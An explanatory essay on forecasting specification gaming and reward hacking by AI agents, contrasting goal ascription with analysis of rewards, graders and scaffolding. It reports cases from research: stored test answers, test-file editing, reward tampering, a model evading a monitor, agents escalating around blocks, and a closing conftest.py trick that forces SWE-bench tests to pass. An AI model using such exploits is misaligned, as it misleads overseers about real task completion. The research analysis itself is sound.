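# Forecasting specification gaming by AI agents: ascribing goals or examining the configuration

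## What specification gaming is and what a forecast of it must say

Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies the literal objective of a task without achieving the outcome its designer intended. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) defined it this way in *Specification gaming*, after collecting about sixty examples from AI research. In one example, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block upside down instead of stacking it. Such cases matter more now because AI agents produce more work than people can check, so automatic scores often replace human review.

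### Objectives, graders and agents

An objective is whatever a designer writes down as the measure of success. A reward is an objective in the form of a number that the system receives for what it does. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, in which an algorithm adjusts the system's policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, so that actions with high rewards become more likely. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that receives a positive reward for moving a mug closer to the sink and a negative one for breaking it. Nothing in this procedure refers to what the designer had in mind, so if the reward is for reducing visible clutter, hiding things under the table scores as well as putting them away.

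The grader is whatever process produces the score. It may be a set of automatic tests, a person, a second language model acting as judge, or a reward model (a network trained to predict human ratings). When the objective is a reward or score, researchers usually call specification gaming "reward hacking". An exploit is a specific, unintended way to get a high score.

A language model alone takes in text and produces text. Engineers turn it into an agent by putting it in a loop, in which software gives the model a prompt, carries out the action its output calls for (such as editing a file), feeds back the result and repeats. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) treats this loop as the most basic piece of an agent's infrastructure. Scaffolding, which many engineers call a "harness", is the software around the model that supplies the loop, tools, memory, permissions and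 instructions. Testing an agent means testing the model and its scaffolding together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out, so a surprising result may come from either.

### A boat and a compiler

*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) describes the best-known case. Researchers used reinforcement learning to train an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route but none for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect how well the agent raced. Instead, the agent circled in an isolated lagoon, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

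Coding agents face the same gap between score and purpose. Their grader is usually a set of tests that run the agent's code on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones. If a developer asks an agent to repair a faulty program, code that merely recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers will pass without fixing the fault.

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) report an extreme case in *SpecBench*. They gave coding agents thirty large programming tasks, showed them one set of tests and held back another, which combined the same features in ways the written specification already required. In one run, the task was to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions. The model first wrote a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the held-out ones. It later wrote a 2,900-line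 table of stored answers to the visible tests, which passed 97 percent of those tests and none of the held-out ones. The search program that managed the attempts, part of the scaffolding around the model, dropped the compiler and kept the table because its rule was to keep whatever scored highest on the visible tests.

A gap between visible and held-out scores doesn't always mean an agent exploited anything. On a database task, some agents wrote a separate piece of code for each type of query. This code passed every visible test but only 35 percent of the held-out ones, which combined query types. Zhao and colleagues count this towards their measure of reward hacking, though they say the agents were not deliberately hacking. *Countdown-Code* (2026) is stricter and holds that passing visible tests while failing held-out ones is not, by itself, evidence of reward hacking. That seems right,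 since a mediocre programmer working in good faith could produce the same scores.

NIST, the US standards institute, judges the validity of a test by what the evaluator intended, whatever the model did or should have understood. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) likewise requires only that an action score highly and that the model's developers or users did not intend it. The boat and the compiler both qualify by either standard, although the boat's agent had no general knowledge from which to work out what a race is for. Modern models do have such knowledge. When METR, a group that tests frontier models, asked OpenAI's model o3 whether one of its exploits fitted the user's intention, o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten. Whether a model knows that an action is unintended may help to explain or predict gaming,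 but the definition does not depend on it.

### The formal definition

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turned the idea into mathematics. Take two reward functions, R₁ and R₂. R₁ might be the proxy, meaning the reward the designer actually wrote, and R₂ the true reward, meaning what the designer cares about. Write J₁(π) and J₂(π) for the total reward that a policy π earns on average under each. The pair is hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

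J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

This means that some change of policy raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. The paper's example is a robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1, but the proxy rewards only a clean attic. The compiler run fits the same pattern, with the visible tests as the proxy and the held-out tests as the closest available measure of the true objective.

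| Policy | Proxy score | True score |
|---|---|---|
| Robot cleans the bedroom and kitchen (π) | 0 | 2 |
| Robot cleans only the attic (π′) | 1 | 1 |
| Agent writes a genuine compiler (π) | 53% | 43% |
| Agent stores the answers (π′) | 97% | 0% |

Suppose the proxy now rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen. If each policy either always cleans a given room or never does, no pair of policies meets the condition, and the proxy is unhackable. That changes if the robot can act by chance. Suppose one policy always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time, while another cleans only the attic, six times in ten. The first has a proxy score of 0.5 and a true score of 1.5, and the second scores 0.6 on both, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher.

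Skalse and colleagues prove that when the set of policies includes every stochastic policy, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if the two rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. Almost any proxy a designer would write is therefore hackable.

The result is less alarming than it sounds, because a proxy counts as hackable if a bad switch exists, however unlikely training is to find it. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and stress that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a looser definition that compares policies with a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under the base policy, and hacking occurs when a policy that optimises the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy does. This is closer to the usual complaint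 about the boat, which is that it played the race worse than an ordinary player would.

### Exploits in training and exploits at work

During reinforcement learning, the algorithm samples many attempts at each task and makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Suppose one attempt in a thousand happens to find an exploit and scores well. The next batch will probably contain slightly more attempts that use the exploit, and each of them strengthens the tendency again, so a behaviour that began as a rare accident can become the usual one.

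Unlike a model in training, a trained model in use is no longer changed by its scores. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) notes in a footnote that the models received no reward for their scores on METR's tests. METR interprets the cheating as evidence of something the models learned in training, which carried over because the tests resembled the training tasks.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues call this "deployment-time specification gaming" and built eight settings to measure it. In one, a model has to complete a batch of tasks, but the file describing one of them is empty. The grader checks little more than the format of the answers. Inventing an answer without mentioning the missing description counts as gaming. In another, one of the tests for a programming problem expects a wrong output. The model may decline to submit, and submitting code that passes every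 test, including the wrong one, counts as gaming.

They compared four pairs of open models, each a model before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. The training raised the rate of exploits in all four pairs, by between 32 and 170 percent. The average increase was far larger in the coding settings (301 percent) than in the others (43 percent), which fits METR's explanation, since the training of these models included coding problems. Part of the increase may also be because, before this training, the models sometimes didn't get far enough into the harder tasks to exploit anything.

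Selection can also favour exploits without training. In the compiler experiment, the search program kept the top scorer, and nobody updated a model. A forecaster therefore has to know whether the score will be used to update the model, to choose among its outputs, or for neither.

### Four questions

"Will this agent game its objective?" is too vague a question for a forecast to be right or wrong about. It covers at least four others:

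1. Where is an exploit possible?
2. Will a given model take it, and how often?
3. When will exploits come to dominate training?
4. How far will the model go if someone closes the easy route?

Nearly every proxy is hackable in principle, so predicting only that a specification will be gamed somewhere is not very useful. A useful forecast names the flaw, as in "this game rewards hitting targets rather than making progress". Flaws are hard to list in advance because they tend to rest on assumptions that, as Krakovna and colleagues put it, "simply never occurred to the designer".

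How often an agent games its specification depends on much more than the model. METR found that o3 exploited its tasks in 0.7 percent of runs on one collection of software tasks, and more than 43 times as often on a collection of AI research tasks. METR suggests this is because the agent could see the whole scoring function on the research tasks, but adds that differences in task difficulty or scaffolding could also explain it. On one of the research tasks, o3 found an exploit in every run. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports mixed results on whether more capable models game more. Two comparisons found that they mostly do, with exceptions for one developer's models in each, while SpecBench found that they game less.

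*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) provides a precise target for forecasts of timing. It defines onset as the first training step t at which Hₜ, the share of sampled attempts that are exploits, reaches one half. In the paper's coding experiments, models with a higher initial exploit rate sometimes took substantially longer to reach onset than models with a lower one. For the same starting model, onset shifted with the order of the tasks, the number of attempts per task and the learning rate, and it varied even between runs with identical settings. A forecast of onset should therefore be a probability distribution over training steps.

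Escalation is the hardest of the four to predict from past behaviour, because that behaviour was mostly recorded while an easy route was open. Rogero describes agents that looked for leaked answers on the web, then for the test's source code, and then, when developers restricted access to it, for ways around the block. In at least one case in 2026, this ended in attacks on outside companies' systems. A low rate of gaming on an easy task is weak evidence about a hard one, since some models that behave well on standard tasks exploit harder versions.

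A forecaster can answer one of these questions without being able to answer another. Someone who had read the scoring rules of CoastRunners could have identified the flaw in them without knowing when the agent would find the lagoon.

### What makes an exploit new

Forecasts are most valuable for exploits nobody has seen, and an exploit can be new in two senses. In the weaker sense, it is a new instance of a known kind. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the developers of the Qwen models, sorts gaming on software-repair tasks into kinds that include looking up the published fix, tampering with the test machinery, and fitting code to the visible tests. An agent that looks up the fix for a fault no agent has worked on before is doing something new only in the weaker sense. There are many such instances. Among the collections that Zhao and colleagues cite, one contains 3,632 runs with exploits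 on 331 tasks, and another sorts its examples into 54 kinds.

An exploit is of a new kind if it fits no category on the list when the forecaster makes the prediction. Such exploits are much harder to foresee, and some methods are built in a way that excludes them. For instance, the simulator that Deng and colleagues built sorted every attempt as correct, hacking or other, and relied on detectors for flaws the researchers already knew about. It could forecast when a known exploit would spread but could not describe an unknown one.

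The line between the two senses also depends on how broad the categories are. Every exploit fits a category as broad as "gets a high score by unintended means", so none would count as a new kind, but with narrow enough categories every exploit would. A claim to have predicted a new kind of exploit means little unless the forecaster fixed the list of kinds beforehand.

There are two main ways to attempt any of these forecasts. The first, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the intentional stance, is to ascribe beliefs and goals to the agent and predict that it will do what is rational given them. The second is to examine the configuration, meaning the actual reward, environment, scaffolding, instructions and training recipe, and derive the behaviour from it without ascribing any goal or belief to the model.

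## Forecasting by ascribing beliefs and goals

People predict one another by asking what the other person wants and knows. Dennett's proposal, which goes back to *Intentional Systems* (1971), is to use the same method on anything it works for, machines included. Dennett's *True Believers* (1981), which became a chapter of the book *The Intentional Stance* (1987), breaks the method into steps:

1. Treat the system as a rational agent.
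2. Work out which beliefs it ought to have, given its situation and purpose.
3. Work out which desires it ought to have, on the same basis.
4. Predict that it will do whatever best serves those desires, given those beliefs.

Dennett also gives rules for filling in the steps. The forecaster assumes the system believes every truth that is relevant to its interests and available from its experience. Ascribing a false belief requires a specific explanation, such as a lie from someone the system had reason to trust. The forecaster starts with obvious desires, such as survival and comfort for people, and adds desires for whatever the system believes will help it satisfy those. The forecaster also assumes perfect rationality at first, then assumes less when the facts require it.

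### Three stances

The intentional stance has two alternatives. Someone who takes the physical stance predicts a system's behavior from its material make-up and the laws of nature. Someone who takes the design stance ignores the material and assumes that the system will work as its designer intended. For example, almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring by looking at the time its owner set, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. But if someone fills the clock with liquid helium, predicting its behavior requires the physical stance.

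Dennett's favourite example is a computer that plays chess. In principle, a physicist could predict its next move by tracing the currents through its circuits, but this would take too long. A programmer with a copy of the program could work out its reply to any move. An opponent who can do neither can still predict the computer's move by asking which move is best for a player who knows the rules and wants to win. For example, the opponent can expect the computer not to take a knight because it "knows" that it would then lose a rook. Bridewell (2022), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously*, makes the same point about Lee Sedol, the Go champion who played against the program AlphaGo. Lee could not predict AlphaGo's moves from its inner workings, so he had to ask what a rational opponent would do.

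The stance also works on a thermostat, which turns off the boiler when it "believes" that the room has reached the temperature it "wants". But it adds very little here, because anyone who knows that a thermostat switches a boiler at a set temperature will make the same prediction without mentioning beliefs.

As Dennett points out, the design stance predicts only designed behaviour. This seriously limits its use in forecasting specification gaming, which is by definition behaviour the designer did not intend. Someone who expected the CoastRunners agent to do what its designers intended would have expected it to race.

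### Four goals for one coding agent

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to write a function that returns the median of a list of numbers, and supplies ten tests. Nine are correct. The tenth has a typing error, so it expects the median of 1, 2, 3 and 4 to be 3, when it is really 2.5. No correct function can pass all ten. (Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues used a similar trap in one of their settings.)

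By Dennett's rule for beliefs, an agent that has read the request and the tests knows that the tenth test is wrong. It also knows that it could pass that test by adding a special case, a line of code that returns 3 for exactly that list. Its behavior depends on its goal, and there are at least four candidates.

If the agent wants to do the task the developer intended, it will write a correct function, report the error and accept passing nine out of ten tests. If it wants to pass the tests, it will add the special case. If it wants to please the grader, what it does depends on what it believes the grader rewards. Or it may have no such goal, only a habit that went along with reward in training, such as adding a special case for any input that fails.

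| Ascription | Tests alone set the score | A judging model also penalises special cases | The developer says the tenth test will not count | Software blocks special cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to do the intended task | Correct function, reports the error | The same | The same | The same |
| Wants to pass the tests | Special case | Special case | Special case | Looks for another way to pass |
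| Wants to please the grader | Special case | Leaves it out or disguises it | Correct function | Looks for another way to score |
| Follows a habit | Special case | Special case | Special case | Tries the special case again, or stops |

When tests alone set the score, three of the four ascriptions lead to the same prediction. A forecaster who sees the agent add a special case can therefore infer that it isn't simply trying to do the intended task, but can infer very little about what it is trying to do. Changing what the agent believes about its grader helps distinguish a wish to please the grader from a wish to pass the tests, and researchers have begun to measure how real models' behavior depends on such beliefs. Distinguishing a wish to pass from a habit of adding special cases requires blocking that route and checking whether the agent looks for another way to pass.

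### Closed routes

Someone who knows only that an agent has added special cases before can predict that it will add more. Ascribing to it a desire to pass the tests also lets them predict that, if special cases stop working, it will look for a substitute it may never have tried, perhaps editing the expected answer in the test file. We expect the same of people. Bridewell gives the example of a driver who looks for another road when the usual one is blocked, and says we would expect the same of a robot that meets a door it cannot open.

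*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* explains that the ascription is worth making in such cases because it allows predictions that would otherwise be impossible. An animal seeks food in many different ways, in response to different sights and smells. No single chemical mechanism covers exactly that range of behaviour, but the desire for food does. A thermostat, by contrast, has only one way of controlling the temperature and won't find another if you disconnect the boiler.

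Substitution can therefore help to tell a strategy from a reflex. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may just have learned that whining gets the door opened. If it keeps whining at an owner who has plainly stopped believing it, the reflex looks more likely.

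Smith and colleagues find the same ambiguity in a model that other researchers trained to assess loan applications. The training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised explicit mentions of nationality. The model learned to describe disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which got past the monitor. It might have been planning to hide something, or it might have picked up a reflex to write critically about some nationalities. Smith and colleagues think the reflex is more likely because the training environment was so narrow, but say further investigation is needed to find out.

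The agents in Rogero's review moved from one route to the next, as a forecaster would expect if they wanted to pass. But separate habits could produce the same sequence if training had rewarded each of them. Ascribing this desire to the agents also would not have been enough to predict which substitute they would use. A forecaster also needs to know which files, tools and network connections the agent can reach.

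### The agent that ran past the coin

The procedure's accuracy depends on its inputs, and desires are the hardest input to get right, partly because an agent can learn a different goal from the one its reward describes. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. The agent received 10 points for the coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always next to a wall at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

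Throughout training, "it wants the coin" and "it wants to go right" had led to the same predictions, and a forecaster who relied on the reward would have chosen the wrong one. A crude measure of success could also have hidden the mistake. In a follow-up, *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023), a standard agent got the moved coin in 59 percent of levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.5 percent. The small difference may only mean that the standard agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava, but a forecaster who saw only the 59 percent could conclude that it wanted coins most of the time.

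Even the agent's apparent goal of going right was uncertain, because it might have been heading for the wall. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. An agent that wanted to reach the wall should stop there or come back to it, but theirs ran straight through on all 114 occasions. However, the critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall. The critic seemed to favour the wall while the component that chose the actions went right, which makes it hard to say what the agent as a whole wanted.

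Small changes in training changed which goal best fitted the agent's behavior. Placing the coin randomly in 2 percent of training levels made the agent much more likely to go for the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere.

The CoinRun agent scored badly on the reward it was trained with, so its behavior isn't strictly specification gaming, in which an agent scores well by unintended means. In both cases, though, a forecaster cannot infer the agent's goal from the reward.

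### Reward as a goal

In 2022 the AI safety researcher Alex Turner made a more general argument of this kind in his essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. He argued that reward only strengthens the computations that came before it, so a system trained by reward need not come to want reward, although many people at the time assumed it would. If a person presses a button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin, the computations just before the reward are about rubbish, so training strengthens those. This need not make the robot care about the button. The fact that training selects for high reward doesn't show that the system will want reward, because training selects equally for anything that always accompanies high reward, such as reaching the right-hand end of a level.

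In the essay, Turner called an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably preferred getting reward to finishing its task when it could do only one of them. He made the fairly narrow prediction that reinforcement learning would not, by itself, produce agents whose main aim was reward.

Some readers took this as a prediction that models would not exploit their tests, and thought that later models had refuted it. In *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, Turner replied that storing the answers to tests is an unintended way of solving a task, which is different from seeking the reward signal for its own sake. Turner cited an experiment in which Anthropic gradually nudged its model Claude towards altering its own reward function, which Claude did in only 8 of 33,000 trials. However, Turner withdrew one of the original arguments, that agents would know nothing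 about reward early in training and so could not learn to seek it. Language models have already learned the concept from text, so training could strengthen thoughts about reward from the start.

Readers of the reply offered other ascriptions. One suggested that o3 really does "want" to "solve the task", where solving it means something closer to what is rewarded than to what people intend, though probably only in certain kinds of coding work. Another brought up a model that was supposed to speed up a function and instead overwrote the timer to read zero. It isn't obvious whether that model was gaming the task or pursuing the measure itself.

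For the median function, Turner's argument gives a reason to doubt that the agent would take over its own reward mechanism, but no reason to doubt that it would add special cases to pass tests.

### Behaviour does not settle the goal

One might hope that enough observation would eventually reveal what an agent wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that it cannot do so without further assumptions. They describe an agent by a reward function R, which represents what it wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions. The agent's policy is then

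π = p(R).

An observer sees π and has to work backwards to p and R. The trouble is that for any policy and any reward function whatever, some planner connects the two. The proof takes one line: choose the planner that outputs π regardless of R. At least three silly pairs fit every policy:

- a planner that always outputs π, with a reward of zero for everything;
- a greedy planner, which takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for anything else;
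- an anti-greedy planner, which takes the action with the lowest reward, with the signs of those rewards reversed.

The agent that adds special cases may want the tests to pass and be good at achieving its goals, or it may want them to fail and be very bad at achieving its goals.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation does not work either. They measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes it. The silly pairs are among the simplest because they contain hardly anything beyond the policy itself, while a realistic account of someone's wants and biases requires a longer program. Reversing both the planner and the reward adds almost nothing to the length, so an observer cannot even use simplicity to tell an agent's wants from their opposites. This part of the argument is not a full proof, since it depends on what counts as a reasonable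 programming language. They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about the planner or the reward, which observation cannot supply.

I think the theorem should worry a forecaster who cares only about prediction less than it first appears to, because it assumes that the observer already knows the complete policy. All the pairs then agree about every action, and there is nothing left to predict. Real forecasters have only a partial record, and pairs that agree on the record can disagree about the next case. Dennett's first step, assuming rationality, helps here because it constrains the planner and so rules out the agent that wants the tests to fail. It doesn't settle whether the goal is the coin or the right-hand end of the level, since an agent could pursue either one competently.

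### Beliefs that change with the prompt

Smith and colleagues describe beliefs, desires and actions as a triad, in which knowing two usually lets you work out the third. An observer can assume that animals want to eat, flee, fight and mate, and infer their beliefs from their actions. But people disagree about what drives language models have, or whether they have any, so a forecaster often has to guess both their desires and their beliefs.

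The beliefs are also unusually unstable. Smith and colleagues told Google's model Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, another company's model. Gemini answered as Qwen and was very hard to talk out of it. They then tried scenes from a test of honesty, including one that casts the model as a Secret Service agent guarding classified documents beneath the White House. In these scenes, telling Gemini once that it could stop role-playing nearly always returned it to its real identity. Smith and colleagues conclude that the Qwen prompt changed what Gemini believed, while the scenes only gave it a part to play. Telling Gemini to "pretend" to be Qwen did not have the same effect, which suggests that it was not just following instructions when it was told it was Qwen.

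This matters for the median function because a change in an agent's beliefs can lead to the same behavior as a change in its desires. If the prompt makes the exercise look like a puzzle in which any passing answer is fair, an agent that wants to do what the developer intends might add the special case, just as an agent that wants to pass the tests would.

Models' answers about themselves are also hard to use as evidence, because a belief that a model shows in one context may be absent in another. When METR asked o3 whether its exploit fitted the user's intention, o3 said no every time. This is good evidence of what o3 would say when asked, but it doesn't establish whether o3 held the same belief while doing the task. Smith and colleagues suggest studying agents that act as well as talk, since an observer can then compare what an agent does with what it says. For example, an agent might edit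 a test file and then report that it genuinely fixed the code.

### Systematic and incoherent failures

The remaining assumption is rationality. If a model's failures are mostly random, no goal will predict them. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, set out to measure how much of a model's error is systematic. They generally ran a model at least 30 times on each question and split its error into two parts:

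error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average behaviour is from the right answer, and variance is how much its attempts scatter around that average. "Error-incoherence" is the share of the error that comes from variance. It runs from 0, when the model makes the same mistake every time, to 1, when its mistakes have no consistent direction.

Their measure for coding tasks records which tests the agent's code passes. For a single test that the agent passes with probability q, the error is 1 − q, the squared bias is (1 − q)² and the variance is q(1 − q). Incoherence is the variance divided by the error, which equals q. An agent that always fails the test has an incoherence of 0, and one that passes nine times in ten has an incoherence of 0.9. A high value can therefore simply mean that the agent usually succeeds and occasionally fails.

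Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all released in 2025, on multiple-choice questions, software repairs or questions about AI safety. They also trained small models to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the minimum of a mathematical function. Errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. The difficulty of the questions might have explained this, since harder questions take longer, so they also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were more incoherent but about as accurate.

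The effect of model size was mixed. Larger Qwen3 models' errors were more coherent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though that trend was noisy. In the imitation task, bias fell faster than variance as models grew, which suggests that they learned the right target sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily. Averaging several attempts reduced the variance. Hägele and colleagues predict that when advanced AI fails at hard tasks, its failures will tend to be inconsistent rather than resemble the pursuit of a stable goal.

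That is a problem for goal ascription in general, but less of one for forecasting exploits. On the software repairs, the measure treats passing every test as correct, so an agent that passed them all by an exploit would count as making no error. Hägele and colleagues believe that none of their tasks had a meaningfully flawed objective. They worry that where an objective is flawed, more capable models would make fewer errors of other kinds, so errors from the gap between the objective and its designers' intent would come to dominate.

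In METR's tests, o3 exploited one research task in every run but hardly ever exploited the software tasks. The first result fits a standing desire for high scores, but someone who ascribed that desire to o3 would have to explain the second, perhaps by supposing that o3 rarely saw a way to cheat on the software tasks.

### A customer who runs away

Stacy, Gabaldon and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Unforeseen via the Intentional Stance*, tried to automate the search for reasons behind unfamiliar behaviour. They considered a petrol station with no human attendant, where software would have to make sense of events nobody had planned for.

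They first built a simulation in which agents learned five behaviours by reinforcement learning, such as going to bed when tired and chopping wood. A program summarised each behaviour as a sequence of events and used the summary to recognise new examples. The method mostly worked, but some behaviours looked alike. For example, the summary for chopping wood perfectly fitted examples of an agent responding to the weather.

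So they added a second program that reasons by analogy, comparing a new event with past events whose reasons it already has and carrying over any reasons that fit. They tried it on one new case, in which a customer is pumping petrol, a stranger walks up and the customer runs away. The program had four past events: an ordinary visit to the station, a chase by an aggressive dog, an attack in a dark alley and a car fire. It inferred that the customer wanted to be safe and that the stranger was dangerous. When the researchers gave it the car fire first, its explanation was instead that some unseen object had caught fire.

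Both explanations account for the running. Stacy and colleagues showed that software can produce plausible ascriptions for an event that is new to it, but they left checking such explanations to future work and did not test whether the ascriptions predict what happens next.

### Fixing the ascription first

Dennett contrasts the intentional stance with astrology, whose predictions come true by luck or because they are so vague that almost any outcome would seem to confirm them. Ascribing goals can fail in the same way, because the goals, beliefs and degree of rationality ascribed to an agent can all be adjusted to fit what it did. If the agent with the faulty test adds a special case, a forecaster can say it wanted to pass. If it reports the error, they can say it wanted to please a grader that it believed would reward honesty. If it submits nonsense, they can say it wasn't rational enough.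 A forecaster who may choose among these explanations after the event will never be wrong, because they haven't predicted anything.

The remedy is to settle the ascription in writing before looking at the case it is meant to predict. The written version should include the agent's goal, its beliefs, the options it knows about and how competent it is, along with what it would do if all of this were right. The permeable wall worked as a test because the agent would stop at the wall if it had one of the candidate goals and run through it if it had the other.

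For the median function, a forecaster might write that the agent wants all ten tests to pass, knows that it can edit the test file and doesn't care who reads the code. The forecaster would then expect the agent to edit the test file if the developer blocks special cases. If the agent instead hands in a correct function with a note about the faulty test, the forecast has failed, and the forecaster cannot then revise it by adding that the agent must have been worried about a reviewer.

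## Forecasting by examining the reward, environment and scaffolding

A forecaster can say a lot about the agent with the faulty test without ascribing goals to it. The agent's score depends on ten tests, one of which requires a wrong answer, and the agent has permission to edit the test file. It can therefore get full marks by adding a special case to its code or by changing the expected answer, but not by writing a correct function and leaving the tests alone.

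This is a configuration description: it comes from the configuration alone and ascribes no goals or beliefs to the model. (The anthropologist Lucy Suchman uses the word "configuration" more broadly, for arrangements of people and machines.)

### Why this is not the design stance

A configuration description is easy to confuse with Dennett's design stance, since neither refers to what a machine wants, but it starts from what the designer built rather than what the designer intended. The design stance fails on CoastRunners because it relies on that intention. Someone who read the game's scoring rules could have worked out that circling would score well without knowing what the designers had in mind.

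The design stance is still useful for the individual parts of the configuration. A forecaster who reads a grader's code assumes that the programming language, the file permissions and the test-running software will work as their makers intended. Exploits often depend on parts that do work as intended. In the median example, the software correctly compares the agent's output with the expected answer, but the expected answer is wrong.

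### Tracing paths to the score

The procedure has three steps:

1. List everything the agent can read and everything it can change, including files, tools, network connections and any text that a judging model will see.
2. Trace every path by which one of those changes can affect the score.
3. Mark the paths along which the score can rise while the task remains undone.

The last step requires knowing what the task was for, so the method relies on the designer's intentions rather than the agent's. People can usually ask the designer.

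Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, provide a way to draw such paths. Their causal influence diagrams contain decisions, a utility (the quantity that an optimal decision maximises) and other variables, with arrows from causes to effects. Here is a small one for the median function, in which the decision is what the agent edits and the utility is the score:

- edits → outputs on the ten tested lists → test results → score
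- edits → expected answers in the test file → test results → score
- edits → outputs on all other lists

Everitt and colleagues say that an agent has an "instrumental control incentive" on a variable X, roughly, if changing how its decision affects X, while holding the decision's other effects fixed, would change the expected utility under every optimal policy. They prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through X to the utility. The outputs on the tested lists and the expected answers both lie on such paths. The outputs on all other lists do not, so getting them right does not affect the score.

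The exploits follow with a little arithmetic. Write f(xᵢ) for the function's output on the i-th tested list and eᵢ for the expected answer. The score is

S = the number of tests i, from 1 to 10, for which f(xᵢ) = eᵢ.

A correct function scores 9, because it returns 2.5 for the tenth list and e₁₀ is 3. The agent can raise S to 10 by changing f on that list alone, which is the special case, or by changing e₁₀ to 2.5. S depends on f only through its outputs for the ten lists, so a table of ten stored answers also scores 10, which is a small version of the compiler exploit.

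The developer can also use the diagram to forecast the effects of changes. If the developer makes the test file read-only, the second path disappears, but special cases still work. If the developer adds hidden tests on other lists, the diagram gains an arrow from the outputs for those lists to the score, so the table of stored answers no longer gets full marks.

The path has to start at a decision. The reason, according to *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019), is that incentives are meant to predict behaviour, and an agent can only control what its decisions can influence. *Agent Incentives* gives the example of a system that recommends posts and earns utility from clicks. Control over a user's original opinions would be valuable because they affect what the user clicks on, but the system cannot change what the user thought before it showed them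 anything. It can change what they think afterwards, so the diagram allows an incentive to manipulate those later opinions.

### Rocks, diamonds and a reward the agent can edit

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses these diagrams to study agents that can influence the process that rewards them. It applies the term "reward tampering" only to such influence. Editing the test file would count, but adding a special case would not, because it leaves the grader unchanged.

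Their running example is a grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designer wants diamonds, but the program mistakenly starts with a reward of +1 for each rock and −1 for each diamond. If the agent steps on the user's square, the user corrects both rewards. Two other squares each reverse the sign of one reward.

Suppose there are two rocks and one diamond. Once the agent has finished pushing, it can be earning one of these amounts at every step:

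| What the agent does | Payment per rock | Payment per diamond | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the payments alone and pushes rocks | +1 | −1 | 2 |
| Visits the user and pushes the diamond | −1 | +1 | 1 |
| Reverses the diamond payment and pushes everything | +1 | +1 | 3 |

Given enough time, an agent that maximises its reward will therefore reverse the diamond payment and collect everything.

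A different learning rule changes the forecast. If the agent judges its plans by the current rewards, regardless of later changes, it gains nothing by reversing a reward. If it also considers that a correction would change its later actions, it will avoid the user and gather rocks. If it ignores that effect, it will neither avoid the user nor touch the other squares, and will gather diamonds as intended. The same grid leads to three different forecasts, so a forecast based on a configuration description that omits the training recipe can be badly wrong.

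Diagrams have limits as forecasting tools. An arrow means only that one thing can affect another, so Everitt and colleagues say a diagram can establish that an incentive is absent but not that one is present. *Agent Incentives* acknowledges that a diagram also can't rank incentives by strength. Whoever draws the diagram has to know which arrows belong in it, and in real software the ones that matter tend to be those that nobody thought to draw.

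### BenchJack

SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, had one of these missing arrows. It gives an agent a real bug report from an open-source project and tests the agent's fix. The tests run in the same container (an isolated software environment) as the agent's code. Before running them, the benchmark restores the original test files but leaves any new files in place. The test runner, pytest, automatically loads any file named conftest.py, so an agent can add a nine-line file with that name that changes every test result to a pass.

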